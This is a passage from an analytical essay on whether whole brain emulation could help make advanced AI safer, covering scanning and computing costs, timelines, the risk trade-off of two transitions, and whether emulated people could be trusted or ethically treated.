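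Critics worry about much milder methods. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) argues that screening may give parents false expectations, encourage them to treat a child as an object, and add to the stigma around traits they reject. He suggests that policymakers consider prohibiting it, though they might eventually allow cautious use against serious late-onset diseases. These concerns are stronger when a child's purpose is to save the world. Such a child might want to be a musician, or might fail to solve alignment despite decades of pressure. Benson-Tilsen himself warns that some parents may try to enlist their children in a cause.

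The benefits would also be unequal at first. Few families can pay the $50,000 to $200,000 that City News Service reports for a screening cycle, and Live Science notes that polygenic scores work poorly for people whose ancestry isn't European. Nucleus tested its intelligence score on siblings of European ancestry. Public funding and research on more diverse populations could reduce both problems, but collecting the data would take time, and people trying to produce researchers quickly would be tempted to start with the families they could already serve.

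## What would it take to emulate a human brain?

Enhanced children would need about two decades to grow up and train as researchers. An emulation project could avoid that wait by copying the brain of an adult who already had the skills. Developers would preserve the brain, scan it, trace its wiring, and work out how its neurons respond to signals and change with experience. They would then run the resulting model on a computer and test whether it behaved like the original.

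Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out this programme in a 2008 roadmap, when it was still largely theoretical. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of progress since then. It estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if neighbouring fields are included.

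Zanichelli and colleagues keep the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which produces the same outputs as the original, and an emulation, which produces them by the same internal process, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model that has learned from someone's diary might imitate their style and opinions very well, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory in the copied brain, or report that there was none.

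### Preserving and scanning the brain

Scanning a brain for emulation destroys it. Technicians first treat the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place, then remove it, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each one. They need enough detail to see every synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another, so each point in the image can be only about 10 to 15 nanometres across. No method comes close to this resolution in a living person. Ordinary brain scanners average over thousands of neurons, and microscopes can't see much deeper than a millimetre because brain tissue scatters light.

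Most existing brain maps come from electron microscopes, which show the shape of every cell but very little of its chemistry. Expansion microscopy is a newer method that can show both. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells to about 16 times its original width, which makes synapses large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope. They can also add dyes that stick to particular proteins, such as the receptors that determine how a neuron reacts to a signal.

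Scanning a human brain would destroy it, so the team could not go back and label a protein that later turned out to matter. Any careful project would therefore practise on complete mouse brains first, and check that it could build working models from them.

### Tracing the wiring

A connectome is a complete map of a brain's neurons and synapses. Software makes it by following each neuron from one image to the next, but it sometimes splits a neuron or joins two together, so people have to check the result. The first connectome, of a worm with about 300 neurons, took 15 years and a lot of tracing with coloured pens. The map of the fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and took 33 person-years of checking.

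Human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The biggest sample so far is about one cubic millimetre, taken during surgery for epilepsy. It contains around 16,000 cells, but the first release included only 104 that people had fully checked, and each took more than 3.5 hours. At that rate, checking all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, which is a year's work for 150 million people.

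*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, reduces human checking about 80-fold. The non-profit E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier by giving every neuron its own combination of proteins, which dyes show as different colours. Many experts now expect the problem to be solved soon. But an 80-fold reduction would still leave nearly 4 billion hours of checking for a human brain, which would cost about $75 billion at $20 an hour. Human connectomes will be affordable only if they need almost no human checking.

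### Learning how neurons respond

Even a perfect connectome, or map of the brain's wiring, wouldn't be enough to emulate a brain. It shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how easily each one fires. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm C. elegans one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

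Researchers could fill in the missing numbers by recording a living brain and adjusting the model until its activity matches. However, different sets of numbers can produce the same activity, so a good match doesn't prove that the numbers are right. The recordings are also far too sparse. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best mouse recordings cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain, and measure each one twice a second, but some neurons can fire more than 50 times a second. Schons estimates that a complete recording of a mouse brain would need 14 billion readings a second, compared with the roughly 2 million these recordings provide, and that a human brain would need 17 trillion.

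There is too little data to emulate even a worm's brain. A model trained on recordings of 284 worms could predict their brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. If accuracy kept improving at the same rate as more worms were added, predicting about two minutes would take recordings of roughly 8,400 worms.

Light can't reach the deep parts of a mouse brain, let alone a human one, so recording every neuron may never be practical. Researchers would have to work out how a neuron behaves from how it looks. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov et al., 2026) proposes training software to do this. Researchers would measure how cells in pieces of living tissue respond to electrical signals and drugs, then scan the same pieces with the important proteins labelled. After enough examples, the software could estimate the behaviour of unrecorded cells and indicate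 how uncertain each estimate was.

The plan is sensible because researchers would need to measure each type of cell and synapse, not every cell in every brain. They have already shown that a synapse's size and type predict part of its strength. But similar-looking synapses can behave differently. Kording and colleagues think the software would need examples from hundreds of synapse types under several conditions, and no such dataset exists. They suggest trying the retina first, because scientists can control exactly what light goes in and measure the signals that come out. They accept that the programme has failed if the method fails even there.

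### What the animal models can do

The following table shows how far mapping and recording had got by late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Best recording of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, checking under way | About 80%, roughly once a second |
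| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Parts of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain, mostly unchecked | About 1%, twice a second |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain, mostly unchecked | About 100 neurons, during surgery |

The most complete worm model, BAAIWorm, includes 136 neurons and a simulated body. It wriggles towards a chemical much as a real worm does, but it covers only this kind of behaviour. The strengths of its connections were chosen to reproduce recorded activity.

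The best fly model, by Philip Shiu and colleagues, uses the real wiring of nearly the whole brain. They gave every neuron the same simple equations and adjusted just one number, the overall strength of a synapse. The model correctly predicted 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that wiring alone can explain some behaviour. But unlike a real fly's neurons, the model's neurons are all silent until somebody stimulates them, and the model can't learn. Shiu also co-wrote the report.

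The zebrafish may soon provide a better test. One team recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours and then scanned the same fish's brain. Schons wrote that the team expected to finish the wiring map in 2026. Researchers could then build a model from the wiring and check it against the recorded activity.

Reports of "uploaded" animals need careful reading. Several teams have built lifelike virtual flies that walk, fly and avoid obstacles, but these mostly run on artificial neural networks that learned the movements from real flies or by trial and error. Anyone who claims to have emulated an animal would need to show that the copied wiring produces the behaviour, and that the model behaves correctly in situations it wasn't adjusted for. Schons wrote in 2026 that no existing model had all four things an emulation needs: the wiring, accurate activity, hormones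 and other influences from outside the neurons, and connections that change with use.

The largest attempt at human scale is a 2024 simulation by researchers at Fudan University in China. It had 86 billion neurons, but the team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one member's brain, and MRI can't show individual neurons. It also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The simulation showed that computers can handle a network of this size, but it provides little evidence about how close anyone is to copying a person's brain.

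### Why the copy has to learn

Suppose a model responded to every signal exactly as the original brain would have at the moment of the scan, but its connections never changed. It might manage a normal conversation for a few minutes. Afterwards it wouldn't remember the conversation, because brains store lasting memories by strengthening, weakening, adding and removing synapses. An emulated alignment researcher like this could read a paper but couldn't build on it the next day.

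*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a report by Zanichelli and colleagues, sets a minimum standard for emulation that covers wiring, cell types, the proportion of neurons and the timing of signals, but not learning. A model could therefore count as an emulation under this standard and still be unable to do any research that took more than a few minutes.

The rules for learning are harder to discover than the rules for responding. Some synapses grow stronger or weaker for less than a second, others change over minutes or hours, and the brain adds and removes connections over days or weeks. The slower changes depend on more complicated chemistry, including the production of new proteins. They are also hard to follow in full detail. Researchers have to destroy a piece of tissue to see everything in it, so they can't look at the same synapse again a week later.

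Small mistakes in these rules could have large effects. People can often think and speak after losing a lot of brain tissue, but a sedative or a few nights without sleep can badly impair their memory. Like a person who can never stop taking a drug, an emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem normal at first and then become less and less like the original person.

### Testing the copy

Developers could begin by checking whether a model predicts brain activity that they didn't use to build it. This test is too easy by itself. The Blue Brain Project built a model of 4.2 million neurons from a rat's cortex, and its activity resembled that of real brains. But the project had no complete wiring map, so it guessed most connections from which neurons passed close to each other. The model could have produced realistic activity even if those connections were wrong.

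A better test is to change something and see whether the model and the animal react the same way. Researchers might switch off one type of neuron or give a drug they hadn't used before. They could also connect the model to a simulated body and watch it in unfamiliar surroundings. To test memory, they could teach a mouse to get through a maze, scan its brain, and see whether an emulation built from the scan could get through it too.

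Testing a human copy would be harder because the original would be dead. Developers could compare the emulation with old recordings and test results, and ask friends whether it seemed like the same person. But a good imitation, like the model that had learned from a diary, might also seem convincing in conversation. Developers would also need to check that the copy learned and matured as the person would have. That could take months or years, and nobody would know exactly how the person would have changed.

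### What would one human scan cost?

A 2026 memo about whether emulation could make AI safer estimates the cost of scanning one human brain. Its author wrote it with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and took most of the data from Zanichelli and colleagues, so it isn't an independent check on their figures. Claude wrote most of the appendices, and at least one calculation there is wrong. A one-millimetre block of tissue that swells 16-fold would be 1.6 centimetres wide, but the appendix gives 16 centimetres, which overstates the volume of gel a thousandfold. The mistake doesn't affect the main estimates, but it's a reason to check them. Zanichelli and colleagues also used language models to draft parts of their report, and say that they reviewed and edited the results.

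With current electron microscopes, a mouse brain takes about 80 microscope-years, meaning 80 microscopes for one year or 20 for four. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so it would take

$$80 \times 2{,}400 = 192{,}000 \text{ microscope-years}.$$

If each microscope works for four years and costs $1 million to buy and another $1 million to maintain, the project would need 48,000 of them, at a total cost of $96 billion. Microscope prices range from $0.5 million to $10 million, so the memo's figure of about $100 billion is only a rough guide. Schons reaches a similar figure by multiplying the expected cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000.

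The memo's cheaper estimate, about $4 billion, relies on expansion microscopy. The best method for tracing wiring this way takes 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years, much longer than with electron microscopy. Another type of light microscope is 56 times as fast, but its images aren't detailed enough. If engineers could combine that speed with the detail of the slower method, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years. At $250,000 per microscope-year, that comes to $4 billion.

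Nobody has built this combination, and the estimate depends on it more than on anything else. With the slower microscopes at the same price, the total would be $225 billion. The cost also depends heavily on how many proteins researchers have to label. Each round of imaging can show four to six, so a scan that needed 20 would take about four rounds and cost around $16 billion. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds. At five per round, 200 proteins would take 40 rounds and cost $160 billion, assuming the tissue survived that many rounds.

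It helps to compare these totals with what researchers pay now. The last three rows of this table work backwards from a total cost.

| Basis | Cost per neuron | Cost for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| First worm connectome | $16,500 | $1,400 trillion |
| Recent maps of small animals | About $100 | $8.6 trillion |
| Electron microscopy, memo's estimate | About $1.20 | $100 billion |
| Faster expansion microscopy, memo's estimate | About 5 cents | $4 billion |
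| Schons's target for a $1 billion connectome | About 1 cent | $1 billion |

The comparison isn't exact, because the price of existing maps includes human checking, while the memo's estimates cover little besides the microscopes. Even with the images compressed 100-fold, storing them for a year could add $2.4 billion at current cloud prices. Still, the price per neuron has fallen by more than 99% since the 1980s, and it would have to fall by almost 99% again to reach even the $100 billion estimate.

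A project would also have to pay to discover the rules of learning. According to the memo, a million experiments on laboratory-grown neurons would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million experiments would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of experiments is closer to what emulation would need. Most of this would be a one-off cost, because people differ more in their wiring than in how their neurons work.

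### What would it cost to run?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a human brain model at normal speed would take about $10^{19}$ calculations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Let $F$ be the number of calculations a second and $M$ the memory that the model needs, and let $f$ and $m$ be what one chip provides. The number of chips is then

$$N = \max\left(\frac{F}{f}, \frac{M}{m}\right).$$

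Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 67 trillion calculations a second on this kind of work and has 80 gigabytes of memory. An emulation would therefore need about 150,000 chips for its calculations, but only 12,500 to 37,500 for its memory.

The memo's estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips assumes that programmers can avoid most of the calculations. A simple program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, even though most neurons fire only a few times a second. A more efficient one would update a synapse only when a signal reached it. Memory would then become the limit, since the computer has to store every synapse whether or not it is active.

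The memo's central figure is 20,000 chips, or about $40,000 an hour at $2 per chip per hour. This includes extra memory for learning, but it depends on operators being able to leave out many of the weakest synapses without changing the person. Nobody has tested this in a detailed brain model. Keeping every synapse would raise the cost to about $80,000 an hour. Schons also gives a figure of 20,000 chips, but he assumes much simpler neurons and better hardware, so the agreement is partly a coincidence.

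These costs would severely limit how many emulated people anyone could run. Running one person continuously for a year would cost about $350 million. Running a thousand would take 20 million chips, about half of the AI computing power projected in the memo for the end of 2026. For comparison, Wen and colleagues' AI research agents cost about $22 an hour each. Chips will improve, and some newer ones already have 288 gigabytes of memory, which would cut the number needed by almost three quarters. But better chips would also make other AI cheaper.

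Emulated people also might not think very fast. The memo estimates that they would probably think one to five times as fast as an ordinary person. The model has to move forward in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must finish one step and exchange signals before they start the next. At five times normal speed, they have 20 millionths of a second for each step. The neuron calculations take about 11 millionths, leaving 9 for everything else. At ten times normal speed, the chips would have only 10 millionths of a second per step, which isn't enough even for the neuron calculations.

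That limit applies to this design, and different hardware might go faster. But even normal speed would be a big advance on the Fudan simulation, which used 14,000 chips and ran at 1/120 of normal speed despite having simpler neurons and far fewer synapses. It was slow mainly because the chips spent so long waiting for signals from each other. Current plans are therefore a long way from producing anything like Arbital's example of fifty emulated researchers who think 10,000 times faster than normal.

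### When could it happen?

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a very small brain, such as a fruit fly's or a young zebrafish's, within three to eight years. If that works, he optimistically estimates that a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which could push it close to 2100.

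His estimate for a human brain is lower than the $100 billion he gives for a connectome at current prices, so it already assumes that scanning gets cheaper. It is also for a generic human brain, built by combining data from many people. Copying a particular researcher, with that person's memories and personality, would be harder. The emulation route needs such a copy, so it would probably be ready later than a generic emulation.

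Schons's optimistic date puts the first human emulation about 22 years away. If developers would otherwise leave the safety range in 8 years, as in the earlier illustration, they would need at least 14 years of restraint before emulated people could begin work on alignment. That is less than the 25 years for the fast version of the enhanced-human route, though the 25 years include five years of alignment research. But emulation is less developed, since nobody has yet emulated a worm, while biologists already know how to raise a healthy child.

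Advanced AI could speed up much of the work by tracing neurons without human help, choosing more informative experiments and writing more efficient programs. The memo estimates that even a superintelligence would probably need about a year, because the remaining steps are physical. Laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and preparing brain tissue takes several weeks. Factories would have to build thousands of microscopes, and the team would want to test the whole process on mice before scanning a person. If everything worked the first time and somebody spent around $10 billion on equipment, the work might take six months.

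A year seems optimistic for an emulation that people could rely on. The team would have only a few months to find out whether it learned correctly over long periods, and running it at five times normal speed would help only a little. Schons is also more doubtful about AI's help in general, because the work has dozens of steps that depend on each other, and making some of them much faster doesn't speed up the whole as much.

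The one-year estimate also has a timing problem, because it applies after somebody has built very advanced AI, while the emulation route is meant to produce emulated people before superintelligence. Developers could use the AI only if they already trusted it to design the procedure and judge whether the copy was faithful. Narrower tools such as PATHFINDER avoid this problem and can make tracing much cheaper, but they can't supply the missing measurements of how neurons respond and learn.

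More money could help collect those measurements, because many of the slow steps, unlike childhood, can happen in parallel. A scan that takes a year with 16,000 microscopes would take about three months with 64,000. Schons thinks that about $100 million would pay for a proper attempt at a very small brain, including repeated scans and recordings of the same animals. It would also show which details a model needs, and so whether a human scan would have to label twenty proteins or hundreds. If well-funded teams still can't emulate a fly or a young fish by the mid-2030s, a human emulation in the 2040s will be very unlikely without much more capable AI.

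## Would emulated people make advanced AI safer?

An emulated researcher might cost tens of billions of dollars to create and hundreds of millions a year to run. The usual reason for wanting one despite the cost is that people whose minds run on computers might be able to build superintelligence more safely than anyone else. Anna Salamon made this case in a 2011 talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. According to MIRI (2014), the talk was joint work with Carl Shulman. Both were on MIRI's staff at the time.

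Salamon and Shulman first point out that people already know a lot about human minds. Developers could use ordinary psychology to choose whom to copy and could design the institutions the copies would work in years before the technology existed. Nobody can prepare for an unfamiliar AI in the same way. An emulation is also software, so its operators could test it, restart it from a saved state and test it again. They could give each copy a limited role and watch it closely. Salamon compared this to the Panopticon, a prison design that lets guards watch every inmate.

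She said the United States built a nuclear bomb four years before any other country. She argued that if a project with a similar lead emulated people who thought 1,000 times as fast as normal, they would have the equivalent of 4,000 years to work on safety before anyone caught up.

At one to five times normal speed, which now seems more likely, the same lead would give each emulated person only 4 to 20 years of thought. A six-month lead would give them 6 to 30 months. The lead would also have to be over everybody, including rivals who were building ordinary AI and had no interest in emulation. Extra copies could do more work in parallel, but they couldn't shorten work that has to happen in sequence.

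Salamon also pointed out that computers would seem slower to people who thought faster. To emulated researchers running at 1,000 times normal speed, a one-day training run would seem to last almost three years, so they would have plenty of time to notice an AI going wrong. At five times normal speed, it would seem to last five days. The extra time would still help them supervise an AI, but they would also spend more of their lives waiting for experiments to finish.

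Salamon's talk abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, cites an informal poll from a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. Salamon was more cautious. She thought emulation would probably improve humanity's chances, but she was least certain that anyone could make it arrive before AGI.

### One dangerous transition or two?

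In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom examined the same idea. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary, lists three possible benefits of emulation and his objections to each.

Emulations might be easier to understand than other AI, because they would behave like the humans they came from. But this would stop being true once somebody modified them, and engineers can design other AI from the start to be easy to understand. The second objection is weaker than it was in 2014, because today's neural networks aren't easy to understand.

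Emulations might also inherit human values. Bostrom objected that copying someone's values might require a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to do a job, so a company could have a profitable emulation before a trustworthy one. He also doubted that human nature is a good enough template, since people often aren't very nice.

The last possible benefit is a slower rise to superintelligence, which would give people more time to react. Emulations need so much computing power that there might be little left for a population explosion. They might also be faster and more numerous than ordinary people without being much more intelligent. Bostrom wasn't sure the rise would be slower, and he thought a slow one would make it more likely that several groups ended up with similar power and none could restrain the others. *Superintelligence 27* adds that progress in emulation could be abrupt.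 A model missing one essential part may be useless, and adding that part could suddenly make it able to do most jobs.

Bostrom's main concern is that humanity would probably have to survive two dangerous transitions, the arrival of emulated people and then the arrival of superintelligent AI. AI built from scratch doesn't have to work like a brain, so it can probably become more powerful than any emulation. Emulated people or someone else would therefore probably build it eventually. If superintelligent AI came first and went well, it could manage the arrival of emulation, so there would be only one dangerous transition.

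Suppose that $p$ is the chance of catastrophe if ordinary people build superintelligent AI directly. Let $e$ be the chance that the arrival of emulated people causes a catastrophe, and $q$ the chance that the AI they go on to build causes one. The total risk with emulation first is

$$e+(1-e)q,$$

which is lower than $p$ only if

$$q<\frac{p-e}{1-e}.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that $p$ is 30% and $e$ is 10%. If emulated people could reduce the risk from AI to 20%, the total risk would be 28%, slightly better than going straight to AI. If they could reduce it only to 25%, the total would be 32.5%. They would have to get the risk from AI below about 22% to justify the extra transition.

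Bostrom gave several reasons to think that emulated people would lower the risk from AI. They would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them. They might be more intelligent than ordinary people, and a smaller gap in ability should make the AI easier to control. The project that created them might also have a longer lead over its competitors. He concluded that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but the overall effect of having two transitions was unclear.

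Most of these reasons are weaker if emulations are slow and expensive. A few hundred people thinking at twice normal speed wouldn't be much better placed than a large laboratory to supervise a superintelligence. But their arrival would also be less dangerous. If it carried only a 2% risk, emulations would need to reduce the risk from AI from 30% to just below 29% for going through both transitions to be worthwhile. Cheap, fast emulations could help much more, but their arrival could also be much more disruptive.

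Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that the second transition would probably be more dangerous, but still prefers emulation first. He argues that someone has to make AI safe eventually, and that a team of fast, able and carefully chosen emulated people would have a better chance than ordinary people. If they failed, ordinary people would probably have failed too. This is persuasive if the emulated people really are that capable. Eth relies partly on an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that they would typically think about 1,000 times as fast as humans, and current designs fall far short of that speed.

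### Could the research produce brain-like AI first?

An emulation project might produce neuromorphic AI before it produces emulated people, a possibility the comparison so far leaves out. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's mechanisms without copying a particular person. Salamon identified this problem in 2011. Emulation needs better computers, better brain imaging and a better understanding of how neurons compute, and all of these could also speed up neuromorphic AI.

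According to Eth, Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous kind. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to align, and it would lack the compassion and other safeguards of a complete human mind. Eth draws a J-shaped curve in which AI first gets less safe as it becomes more like a brain, and gets safer only when it is close to a faithful copy.

The earlier example shows how much this could matter. Suppose emulated people would be very good at alignment and could cut the risk from AI from 30% to 10%. With a 10% risk from their own arrival, the total would be 19%. Now let $s$ be the chance that the project leads to neuromorphic AI first, and $n$ the chance that such an AI causes a catastrophe. The total becomes

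$$sn+(1-s)\bigl(e+(1-e)q\bigr).$$

If $n$ is 45%, a project with a 50% chance of producing neuromorphic AI first would have a total risk of 32%, higher than the 30% from going straight to AI. The project would reduce the risk only if that chance, $s$, were below about 42%.

Eth proposes working on tools that emulation needs more than neuromorphic AI does. He argues that much of the brain's computing happens inside cells and synapses, and that researchers have to observe it in a living brain. To do so, they would need nanoscale neural probes, which nobody has yet built. Developers of neuromorphic AI might not need so much detail, because they could replace any mechanism they didn't understand with one of their own.

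These probes might bring both technologies forward, but Eth thinks they could still help. If neuromorphic AI would otherwise arrive two years before emulation, and probes sped up neuromorphic AI by three years and emulation by six, emulation would arrive a year earlier than neuromorphic AI. If other AI was already due 15 years before either of them, it would still come first. Probes would therefore be more likely to change the order of the two brain-based technologies, whose arrival dates are close together, than to put neuromorphic AI ahead of everything else.

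This depends on the people who benefit from the probes being the ones who want emulation. But Eth acknowledges that probes would also help neuroscientists work out what neural circuits do, and neuromorphic AI needs that kind of understanding. Also, if Kording and colleagues' plan to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure works, emulation would not need the probes.

A recent essay on emulation is much harsher, arguing that research towards it is harmful by default. According to the essay, a complete human emulation would be very valuable, but solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would be bad. Some parts of the brain are much easier to copy than others, so researchers will have many partial emulations before they have a whole one. They will be tempted to use machine learning to fill the gaps. It's easier to train a replacement part that works than one that works as the human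 original did, so the result may become more capable without becoming more human.

For example, researchers might emulate a mouse brain as a harmless step towards a human one. Somebody else could then take the emulated cortex, make it far larger, and train it as an ordinary AI. The emulation project could try to keep its methods secret, but it would need many specialists for many years, and according to the essay, it probably couldn't prevent leaks. Others also want this knowledge. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with about $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist wants to collect data that would help discover the brain's core algorithm.

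One commenter agrees that a project to build complete emulations is probably harmful, but defends mapping the brain's wiring. They think the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which scientists can already study in small samples. A map of the whole brain would be only a snapshot and would reveal little more about how the cortex learns.

Such a map could be much more useful for studying what people want. Older parts of the brain contain a few thousand groups of neurons that produce innate drives, such as those behind loneliness and compassion. The commenter estimates that scientists describe about ten of these groups in detail each year, so describing them all at that rate would take centuries. A wiring map could show researchers which groups to study first. Since companies can build powerful AI without knowing how compassion works, the results might help alignment while doing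 little to speed up AI.

The essay's author replied that research which avoids the core of how intelligence works is probably safe but also unlikely to solve alignment. People have often justified dangerous work by saying that its safety benefits outweighed a small acceleration of AI progress, and the author doesn't trust those who fund research to recognise the cases where this is true. The commenter answered that each project should be judged separately, and that this distrust would rule out nearly all published work on alignment. They disagree mainly about how much acceleration to accept in return for progress on alignment.

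The commenter has the better argument about wiring maps, which reveal much less than a working model of how neurons learn. But a map alone isn't enough to emulate a person, so that argument doesn't justify the rest of an emulation programme.

Another commenter objects that AI companies are making rapid progress anyway, so a few ideas from neuroscience would hardly matter. The 2026 memo on emulation offers some support, estimating that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day, although Claude drafted this calculation. The essay's author replies that ideas from the brain would matter more if governments had halted AI development, because brain-like methods might need less computing power and be easier to develop in secret. Emulation is also most likely to have enough time to succeed during a halt, so governments that chose this route would probably have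 to regulate the neuroscience as well.

### Could anyone trust the copies?

Shulman (2012) wrote in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, had humane moral sentiments, and were loyal to the existing order or to humanity. A copy of a kind and sensible person might not meet this standard.

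The copy might contain errors. Eth expects small errors to be tolerable because brains are resilient, but less so when they affect the rules for learning. An inaccurate upload might be "effectively drunk or insane", according to the memo. Eth thinks psychologists and psychiatrists could screen for antisocial tendencies, and they would have a much better idea of what to look for than with an unfamiliar AI. But their methods were developed by studying people with bodies and ordinary lives, and nobody has experience with a person who has woken up inside a computer, knows that their original is dead, and can meet a hundred copies of themselves.

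Editing could change even an accurate copy. Salamon warned that once people start editing, "the brains can become inhuman fast". A crude way to make an emulation more intelligent would be to change thousands of copies at random and keep the best. Most random changes to a brain are harmful, so this would also create many damaged people. The emulated people most willing to do this to themselves would be those who weren't horrified by it, and they may be the wrong people to make more powerful.

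Eth hopes that emulated people would avoid changing themselves in ways that might give them values they didn't want. They would have good reason to, but they would need to recognise such a change before making it. They could keep an unmodified copy to judge the result, as long as the copy could still understand the new version. Slow, small changes would therefore be much safer than a sudden leap in ability.

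Copying makes testing easier, but it raises the standard an emulation has to meet. Suppose developers gave a copy 1,000 realistic chances to betray them, restarting it each time so that it couldn't learn from earlier tests, and it never betrayed them. They could be 95% confident that it would betray them less than about 0.3% of the time in similar situations. If 1,000 copies then each faced ten real temptations, the developers could still see up to about 30 betrayals. These might also happen all at once, because copies of one person are likely to react to the same situation in the same way.

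Restarting a copy creates a different problem because it can undo changes in the person's views. Salamon noted that operators could save someone at peak productivity and restore that state whenever the person began to feel differently. She joked that "Big Brother" could use the same method to keep people's goals as he wanted them. Such resets would prevent people's values from drifting, but also stop them from changing their minds for good reasons. An alignment researcher who became convinced that the project was dangerous might be returned to a state from before they reached that conclusion.

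Much would therefore depend on who owned the copies. A government or company could fill its whole security service with copies of one loyal person, so it wouldn't need the cooperation of people who might refuse an illegal order. Salamon also worried that a group of copies could take over by outcompeting everyone else or hacking. Carlsmith thinks people rely on limits to individual power, which copying would remove.

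Eth expects the first emulated people to be more ethical than average, because the public would debate whom to copy and most people would prefer someone better than themselves. But he concedes that unethical people might pay for their own scans, and that market forces could later favour the most profitable workers. The first volunteers would also have to accept a procedure that kills them, so they might be unusually willing to take risks. A project could avoid this by scanning people who had already died and whose brains were preserved well enough, but it would have far fewer people to choose from.

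An accurate, unedited emulation of a person seems easier to trust than an AI of similar ability with unknown motives. The memo's argument against this is that developers can already see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and will have put far more effort into training and testing the model. But operators could also read the state of every neuron in an emulation, and they would struggle to understand what they saw in either kind of mind.

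### What could they do that others couldn't?

According to the memo, emulated people probably wouldn't be worth using for any of the several jobs it considers. It gives a rough guess of about 10% for the chance that copies of trusted people would offer a safety benefit that wasn't available more cheaply.

The most obvious job for emulated people is alignment research. An hour of an emulated person's thought would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, depending on how fast they ran, while a senior professional charges about $200 an hour, so a project could hire 40 to 200 people for the price of running one emulation. AI would be cheaper still and, according to the memo, would probably arrive before emulation.

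The best argument for emulating people is that some may be impossible to replace. If only 20 researchers in the world could do the hardest work on alignment, no salary would produce another 100. A government might then consider $35 billion a year a reasonable price for 100 copies of the best one, especially if it had halted AI development and didn't trust AI to do the research. But the copies would all share that person's blind spots. If thousands of people could do the work nearly as well, hiring them would be a much better use of the money.

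A more ambitious plan is to improve an emulated person step by step until they become a superintelligence. According to the memo, this would work only if other developers stopped improving ordinary AI in the meantime, since ordinary AI would be more capable and easier to improve. The memo also argues that making a person much more intelligent is a bigger change than giving them a drug, and that engineers would find its effects harder to interpret than the effects of changing a system they had designed.

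Defenders can reply that an emulated person at least starts with human values, which nobody yet knows how to give an AI reliably. Developers could also stop after a modest gain in intelligence and let the improved people decide whether to go further. Eth adds that the brain's messiness would slow an emulation's improvement, so people would have more time to stop it if it became dangerous. These are good reasons to prefer an emulation if both technologies are available, but they don't help a developer who has to compete with ordinary AI.

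Emulated people might also give other AI systems a record of human values to learn from. According to the memo, this would add little, because language models have already learned much about values from human writing, and researchers can interview people instead of scanning their brains, which would kill them. One person's brain also wouldn't represent everyone, so a project might have to scan many people. The hardest thing to learn would be what people would value after years of reflection, because the emulation would have to stay accurate for that long.

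Unlike a person's writing, an emulation would contain the mechanisms that make the person care about things, including mechanisms the person couldn't describe. Researchers could also ask the same copy a question in a hundred ways, restarting it each time, to see which answers depended on the wording. This would be valuable for science, but studying the brain circuits behind human drives might provide much of the benefit sooner and at lower cost.

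### What would developers owe them?

A copy accurate enough to have a person's motives may also be a person. Nobody knows whether a computer model of a brain would have experiences. But a developer who trusts the copy because it is similar to a human can't easily justify treating it as equipment, since the case for giving it rights rests on the same similarity.

Philosophers have begun to examine this conflict. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, focuses on how vulnerable conscious emulations would probably be. Their operators would control everything they saw and could pause, copy or delete them without warning. Someone who stole a copy could secretly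 torture it, or thousands of copies of it.

The ethical problem would begin with animals, before anyone copied a human. *Can software suffer?* (2014) reports on an article by Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, about the ethics of emulating human and animal brains. Many of a project's early mouse models would be faulty, and if emulated animals can suffer, a faulty model might be in constant pain it could not show.

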